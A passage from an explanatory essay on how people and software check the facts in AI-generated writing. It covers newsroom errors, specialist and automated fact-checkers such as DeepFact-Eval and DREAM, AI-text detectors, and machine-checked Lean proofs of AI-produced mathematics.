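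CNET's editor said that only a small number of the articles needed substantial correction, and that others had transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague wording. Poynter (2023), the journalism institute, described numerous articles that CNET had to retract or significantly fix because of factual errors and plagiarism. It doubted whether the fact-checking had been anywhere near thorough enough, "if indeed it happened". That doubt limits what the case can prove about human review. If editors really checked all 77 articles, they did a poor job of catching errors, but if some of them read only for style, the case is better evidence about the label "fact-checked" than about how well people check.

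The model behind those articles is long out of date, but newer experiments have had the same problem on a smaller scale. In *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, Arana (2026) reports that the Daily Beast had AI write 150-word summaries of news stories, and an error got through despite guardrails.

### Too little time, and nobody assigned to the facts

Some reviewers miss errors because they can't look at everything. In *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, Waugh (2026) counted at least 52 articles under one name on the business site Quartz on 8 October 2026. Their subjects included dog breeds, the energy sector, drug research and cybersecurity. Waugh puts the reporter's output at around 20,000 words a day and says most of it rewrites other outlets' reporting.

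In an eight-hour day, 52 articles leave just over nine minutes each for finding the story, generating the text, checking it and publishing it. At the pace Thomson and Reiter allowed for basketball reports, 25 minutes for about 300 words, checking 20,000 words would take nearly 28 hours. A rewrite is quicker to check than a report based on many sources, because everything may be on one page, and colleagues may share the work. But one person could not check every claim in 52 articles a day, and few people are experts on both dog breeds and cybersecurity. This doesn't prove that any of the articles is wrong.

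Research reports take far longer to check. Huang and colleagues needed over 400 hours of skilled work to settle 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim.

Tired people also check less. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing invented quotations. The reporter had tried to use Claude to pull quotations from a blog post, but the blog blocked it. He then tried ChatGPT, which made some up. Techdirt reports that he was tired and ill and didn't check the output carefully enough. An editor reading the article would have seen plausible quotations from a named blogger, supplied by a reporter who would normally have copied them from the page.

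Editors have always relied on experts to get the facts right. In *Generative AI has broken the subject matter expert/editor relationship*, Andrew describes how this worked for the team that publishes technical articles for Google's Chrome browser. Experts sent in drafts that might need a lot of rewriting, but the editors could generally assume that the technical content was right. The editors tried out the steps, asked about anything unclear and improved the prose. They could usually tell when a writer didn't know the subject.

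Drafts now arrive polished but sometimes contain errors, and Andrew gives two causes. An expert may write something correct and then have an AI tool tidy it, without noticing that the tool has changed some code or the meaning of a sentence. Or an employer may expect the expert to cover more ground, so the expert asks a chatbot about unfamiliar subjects. In both cases, the expert assumes the text still reflects their knowledge, the editor assumes the expert has checked it, and nobody checks the final wording.

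Andrew's editors now ask whether software really has the functions a draft mentions, and whether the person quoted said those words. This takes writers who know enough to ask, and enough of them to handle the extra work. Andrew describes one team's experience and reports no serious published error at Chrome so far, so the account is better evidence that the workload has changed than that errors have become more common. Poynter gave editors much the same advice three years before the Ars Technica case, telling them to check information they might previously have trusted the writer to get right.

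Part of the remedy costs little: the expert can confirm the facts in the final version, after the last pass through any AI tool.

### Human-written work gets past reviewers too

Reviewers also miss errors in text written by people. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) studies correction notices from Nikkei, the Japanese business newspaper. The articles had been proofread well enough to contain few grammatical errors, but they still had factual mistakes that needed a published correction. *To Err Is Human* (2025) looks for faulty mathematics, contradictions and miscalculations in papers from three leading AI conferences and journals. Peer reviewers had already missed any such mistakes in the published papers.

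Reviewers can miss most of the problems in human writing. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, put eight weaknesses into a medical paper and sent it to reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average, and 16 per cent mentioned none. Huang and colleagues' specialists did well by comparison, though the BMJ's reviewers were assessing a whole paper and nobody had asked them to check each claim.

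CNET's record also looks less unusual beside that of newspapers. It corrected 53 per cent of its generated explainers, while people named in American newspaper stories reported factual errors in 48 per cent of the stories. The methods differed, since CNET was auditing itself and the newspaper sources were judging stories about themselves. Still, review seems to fail about as often on text written by people, so the CNET case is not proof of a weakness specific to generated text.

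However, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), the closest thing to a direct comparison, found hallucinated claims more often in articles that software had labelled as AI-generated than in those it had labelled as human-written. Researchers checked 100 published articles from each group and found at least one such claim, such as a fabricated quotation, a wrong statistic or a misdated event, in 41 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second.

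That is a large gap in the articles readers received. But newspapers that publish generated articles may also employ fewer editors or cover different subjects. The 5 per cent also can't be the full error rate for human journalism, given what newspaper sources report. Even a fair comparison of published articles couldn't show whether reviewers are worse at checking generated text. Suppose a human draft has two errors and the editor catches half, while a generated draft has ten and the editor catches 80 per cent. The generated article is published with twice as many errors, although the editor caught a larger share of them.

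Settling the question would take an experiment on drafts with known errors. Researchers could commission pairs of articles on the same subjects, one from a professional writer and one from a current model, and have specialists go through both slowly and list every error they could find. They would then plant the same extra errors in both. Working editors would review one version or the other under normal deadlines, and only half of them would know where the draft came from.

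The planted errors would show whether the surrounding prose makes an identical mistake harder to see, and the original errors would show whether models make the kinds of mistakes editors tend to miss. Comparing editors who knew the source with those who didn't would show whether labelling the source makes editors more careful. The researchers would also need to count correct statements that editors wrongly changed, because otherwise an editor who queried everything would score best.

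Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran a similar test on software, with 100 errors planted in 10 psychology papers. The seven errors that no system found were all deletions, where Litvak had removed information instead of inserting a mistake. An experiment on editors should therefore include missing facts as well as false ones. It would also need about 350 errors in each kind of draft to tell a catch rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 with reasonable confidence, and more if some editors are much better than others.

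## What automatic checking can and cannot catch

Checking programs differ mainly in whether they compare a claim with a catalogue, the cited source, the wider web, or the rest of the article. An editor told only that a draft "passed an automatic check" doesn't know which comparison the program made.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What it typically misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tool | A reference | Whether the work exists | A real source that lacks the claim |
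| Support checker | A claim and its cited source | Whether the source contains the claim | A false claim that the source also makes |
| Open-ended checker | A claim, with or without a citation | A verdict and the evidence for it | A wrong detail in a mostly true sentence |
| Consistency checker | The whole article | Statements that conflict | False statements that agree with each other |

### Checking the references

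A lookup tool takes the title, authors or web address from each reference, searches a catalogue or tries the link, and reports whether it found a match. It would have caught the invented sources in the flagged student articles on Wikipedia, but far more of those articles cited real sources that didn't support the text, and a lookup doesn't check for that. A source with no match may still be real, since many parish registers and old local newspapers aren't in any online catalogue.

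Huang and colleagues planted an error that a lookup tool would miss. A generated report cited one paper for a finding about how antibiotic resistance genes spread, and another for an observation about such genes in soil bacteria. The researchers swapped the two papers' names. Both papers exist, and either could plausibly be the source of either claim.

A support checker would have to open the papers. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, describe one that forms part of a set of programs for judging deep research reports. It lists the checkable claims in a report, leaving out opinions and remarks about what the next section discusses. It then downloads the page cited for each claim, and a language model labels the claim supported, partially supported, neutral, contradicted or unverifiable. The score is

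(supported + half of partially supported) / (supported + partially supported + neutral + contradicted)

This calculation excludes unverifiable claims. If a report cites sources for 40 claims, and the checker finds 20 supported, 10 neutral and 10 unverifiable, the score is 20/30, or 67 per cent, although the checker confirmed only half the claims. An editor needs a list of the ten unverifiable claims as well as the score.

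A support checker also misses claims that have no citation. Ben Avraham and colleagues tested three open-source deep research systems, and the one that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for factual accuracy, with 58 out of 100. It scored under 5 for citations, mainly because it rarely attached a source to a claim.

Automatic checking can also miss a false claim when the cited source supports it. Ben Avraham's group prepared 15 pairs of claims, one true and one plausible but false, and gave every claim a citation that supported it. They then replaced more and more of the true claims with false ones. An older support checker's score didn't change, because the sources still matched. The score from DREAM's open-ended checker fell roughly in proportion to the share of false claims.

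### Searching for other evidence

An open-ended checker looks for evidence beyond the cited source. Older ones such as SAFE judge a claim from the short extracts that appear in search results. That may be enough for a birth date, but the support for a research finding often runs through a whole document. DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built to challenge their specialists' verdicts, takes a sentence and the report it came from, and works as follows:

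1. It reads the whole report to establish what the sentence refers to, such as which study "the study" means.
2. It writes up to five search queries, each aimed at a different group of relevant documents.
3. It runs the queries on Google, and a cheaper model summarises each document found.
4. It puts follow-up questions to each document, to recover details that the summary left out.
5. It decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, it can search once more. Otherwise it labels the sentence supported, contradicted or inconclusive, and gives its reasons.

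Huang and colleagues compared it with other checkers on 621 sentences from research reports, counting both contradicted and inconclusive sentences as unsupported. The share of unsupported sentences flagged is calculated here from the other scores they report. The costs use December 2025 prices.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences approved | Unsupported sentences flagged | Cost per sentence |
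|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | about 80% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | about 60% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | about 20% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | about 55% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | about 75% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | about 80% | not given |

(All but the last ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.)

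About 60 per cent of the sentences were supported, so a program that approved everything would have scored about 60 per cent, slightly more than SAFE or FIRE. SAFE flagged most of the unsupported sentences, but only because it rejected most sentences, supported or not. GPT-Researcher, a deep research system that the researchers adapted for checking, approved nearly everything.

The cheaper version of DeepFact-Eval, which checks related sentences together, catches fewer bad sentences than the more expensive version but approves good ones just as often. Its overall accuracy is only seven points lower, and Huang and colleagues describe the loss as minor. But an editor wants a checker to catch bad sentences, so overall accuracy also understates what the editor loses with the cheaper version.

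At these prices, checking an article of 100 sentences costs 116 dollars, or 21 dollars if done in groups of ten. The specialists earned about 30 dollars an hour and took 25 minutes per claim on average, so each claim cost about 12.50 dollars. Even without grouping, automatic checking costs about a tenth as much as a specialist, though that is still expensive for a basketball report.

The accuracy figures probably overstate DeepFact-Eval's performance a little. In the last two rounds of the study, specialists changed their verdicts after reading its arguments, so those arguments influenced the answer key. However, it also did at least as well as any rival on the planted claims, whose answers the researchers had fixed beforehand. On two older sets of claims, it agreed with the recorded answers 85 and 82 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues re-examined the disagreements and raised these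 figures to about 95 and 93 per cent. They didn't re-examine the cases where the program and the answer key agreed, so any mistake the two shared still counts as correct.

Researchers describe three ways the checking program DeepFact-Eval can fail. Sometimes its searches miss an important document. Sometimes it finds a passage that nearly matches the claim and accepts it without checking further. For example, it approved a claim that a research team had trained a special model to judge long texts, because a later paper described the team's work that way. The team had in fact used existing models. The program can also confirm the main point of a sentence and miss an error in a detail. One sentence listed the question sets in a study and called them all "multi-hop", meaning that each question takes several steps to answer. DeepFact-Eval confirmed the list but missed that one set consists mostly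 of single-step questions.

The wording of a search can also bias the evidence. A search for "Apollo 11 47.5 kilograms of rock" will favour pages with that figure, including any that make the same mistake, over the NASA paper that gives 21.5 kilograms. DREAM's open-ended checker avoids this by turning each claim into neutral queries. In Ben Avraham and colleagues' example, it searches for "current inflation rate" rather than "inflation dropped to 2%".

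DREAM does this for the 30 most important claims in a report. A model then searches the pages once for passages that confirm each claim and once for passages that contradict it, and a judge model weighs the two sets. The second search makes the checker less likely to stop at the first page that supports the claim. The test with 15 pairs of claims used all these steps together, so it doesn't show how much the neutral wording contributes. Ben Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the steps make the method slower and more expensive than asking a model for a single judgement.

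Searching can also reveal what an article leaves out. Another DREAM program researches the subject separately and turns the essential facts into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a report on TikTok's legal position in the United States gives the latest deadline for its sale. To test this, the researchers had a system write three sets of reports on 20 fast-changing subjects. Reports written with current information covered 79 per cent of the essential facts, compared with 45 per cent when the system had nothing newer than January 2025 and 22 per cent when it had nothing newer than January 2024. An older test with fixed criteria rated the current reports and the January 2025 ones as equally comprehensive.

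### Comparing the article with itself

A consistency checker needs only the article. It collects the statements about each person, date and quantity, compares those on the same subject, and reports any that can't all be true. In the first paragraph about Edna Thorley, it should catch the wrong length of service and the wrong percentage. A support checker would pass the 28 years, because the obituary contains that number.

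The program can't identify which of two conflicting statements is wrong. It also misses errors that are consistent with each other, such as a ten-day Apollo 11 flight that ends on 26 July. It may also flag statements that don't conflict, for example that Thorley worked in the clerk's office for 28 years and that she was clerk for 26.

Gaps in an argument are harder to detect because the statements around them may not contradict each other. Ben Avraham and colleagues produced two fluent reports on each of ten complex questions, one of them with deliberate flaws such as circular arguments. A judge model with general criteria marked the flawed reports down by about 9 per cent on average and rated several of them above the sound ones. DREAM first writes probing questions about the subject, each with a plan for checking the report's reasoning against outside evidence. It marked the flawed reports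 down by about 40 per cent. This result is promising, but a circular argument planted on purpose may be easier to find than the missing step in the fact-checking article on carbon dioxide.

### When the writer and the checker share an error

Suppose two checkers each miss 20 per cent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, the second misses 20 per cent of what the first missed, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. If they miss the same errors, the second finds nothing new, and together they still miss 20 per cent. Most pairs will fall in between. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, they would together miss 12 per cent.

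Whether a model repeats its own error depends on where the error came from. If it guessed Thorley's birthday, asking again in a new conversation will probably produce a different date, which exposes the guess. But if the mistake was common in the training text, the model is likely to repeat it each time. Showing the model the draft can make repetition more likely, because it then writes its verdict as a continuation of text that already states the error.

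Better evidence seems to help more than a better model. In the test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was 69 per cent accurate in GPT-Researcher and 83 per cent accurate in DeepFact-Eval, which reads the evidence more closely. Switching DeepFact-Eval to GPT-5 added only about four points. Qwen-3-32B, a weaker open model, scored 72.5 per cent in DeepFact-Eval, higher than GPT-4.1 scored in any rival program.

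A second checking program also helped, even when it ran on the same model as the first. Huang and colleagues had three programs review one another's verdicts on the planted claims. Two of them used GPT-4.1 but searched in different ways. In every pairing, the reviewed verdicts were more accurate than the originals. It made little difference whether the stronger program reviewed the weaker or the reverse, which suggests the gain came from pooling what the two had found.

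People and programs may share fewer mistakes. Working alone, the specialists misjudged 39 per cent of the planted claims, and the first program they worked with misjudged 27 per cent. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on 10.7 per cent of the claims. The actual figure was 11.2 per cent, so their mistakes were almost unrelated, at least on these 143 claims.

Agreement between models is weaker reassurance. When Ben Avraham and colleagues replaced DREAM's judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two Chinese models, the research systems ranked in the same order on every measure except writing quality. The three judges may have agreed because they were right, or because they read the same pages. Any model that relies on NASA's overview of Apollo 11 will put Armstrong's first step 18 minutes too late, and can correct the time only if it also finds the flight log.

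### What AI-text detectors are good for

An AI-text detector such as Pangram analyzes only the wording of a text and doesn't check whether its claims are true. It may still flag a generated article after an editor has corrected every fact, and it probably won't flag a false article written by a person.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested three detectors in the versions available in June 2026. The test used passages by well-known authors, written before ChatGPT, and passages generated by three leading models. The models were either given a simple prompt or given five samples of a particular author's writing to imitate.

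| Mistake | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged a human passage | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Missed an AI passage from a simple prompt | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Missed an AI passage imitating an author | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

Most of Pangram's misses were in scientific writing, where it failed to detect 25 of 99 imitations, including 16 of the 33 by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its record on human text is excellent, but with a sample of only 495, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. Pangram puts the rate at 1 in 10,000 and says the detector works best on texts of more than a few hundred words.

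In an earlier University of Chicago study, the AI-text detector Pangram almost never mislabeled medium and long texts, whether written by humans or AI, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. The study used 1,992 human passages, including news articles and blog posts.

Both studies used passages that were entirely human or entirely generated, while editors often see a mixture. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on tasks that Wikipedia editors might give a model: writing a paragraph, summarising an article and making a passage more neutral. The resulting text was closer to human writing than articles generated from a one-line prompt. Detectors trained on labelled examples averaged 78 per cent accuracy, and the others averaged 58 per cent.

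A detector is still useful for deciding what to check first. Suppose a model wrote 100 of 1,000 new articles and people wrote the rest, and a detector flags 90 of the generated articles and nothing else. Suppose also that two-thirds of the generated articles and a tenth of the others have serious citation faults. Reviewers who read the 90 flagged articles will find about 60 with faults, while 90 articles picked at random would contain about 14. But the 910 unflagged articles still include about 97 with faults, 90 of which were written by people.

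Wiki Education uses Pangram in this way, and 87 per cent of the instructors who received its alerts and answered a survey rated them useful. Wiki Education is also looking for software that would compare claims with their sources across Wikipedia. This software would look directly for claims that their sources don't support, whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

### Proofs that a machine can check

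Mathematics allows a stricter check than prose does. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step. The kernel needs no outside sources because a proof depends only on its assumptions and the rules of logic. But logic alone can't establish the weight of the Apollo 11 samples, so a checker has to find a record of the measurement.

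On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement, the Chinese finance portal 金融界 reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

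About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. A sign error is easy to overlook in a long written proof, but Lean's kernel rejects a step that depends on the wrong sign, because that step doesn't follow from the one before.

People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a faulty version that covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempted proof, so people would discover the mistake.

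A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code adds a condition that the paper doesn't mention, the proof may pass, and a reader may think it establishes the paper's stronger result. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, calls the resulting theorem "true and off target".

The code may also prove less than the main result without anyone having made a mistake. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary in the paper, which Xena considers impressive in itself. Somebody who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily think the conjecture itself had been machine-checked.

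Comparing the two statements can be a large job. The AI company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works.

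Someone also has to run the code and check that it doesn't contain "sorry", a command that lets an unproved step through. Running it can take more memory than an ordinary computer has. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Xena post's author could compile it only after Anthropic lent them a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean doesn't check the prose around a proof either. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid motion. Anyone with the equipment can repeat that check. But a reader has to compare the theorem with the official wording of the problem to confirm OpenAI's statement that the result resolves a Millennium Prize problem.

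The kernel also cannot check whether a paper properly credits earlier work. In August 2026, experts complained that two of OpenAI's results used earlier ideas without citing them properly, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates to the paper. A paper can contain a correct proof and still credit the wrong people in its introduction, and it takes someone who knows the earlier papers to notice.
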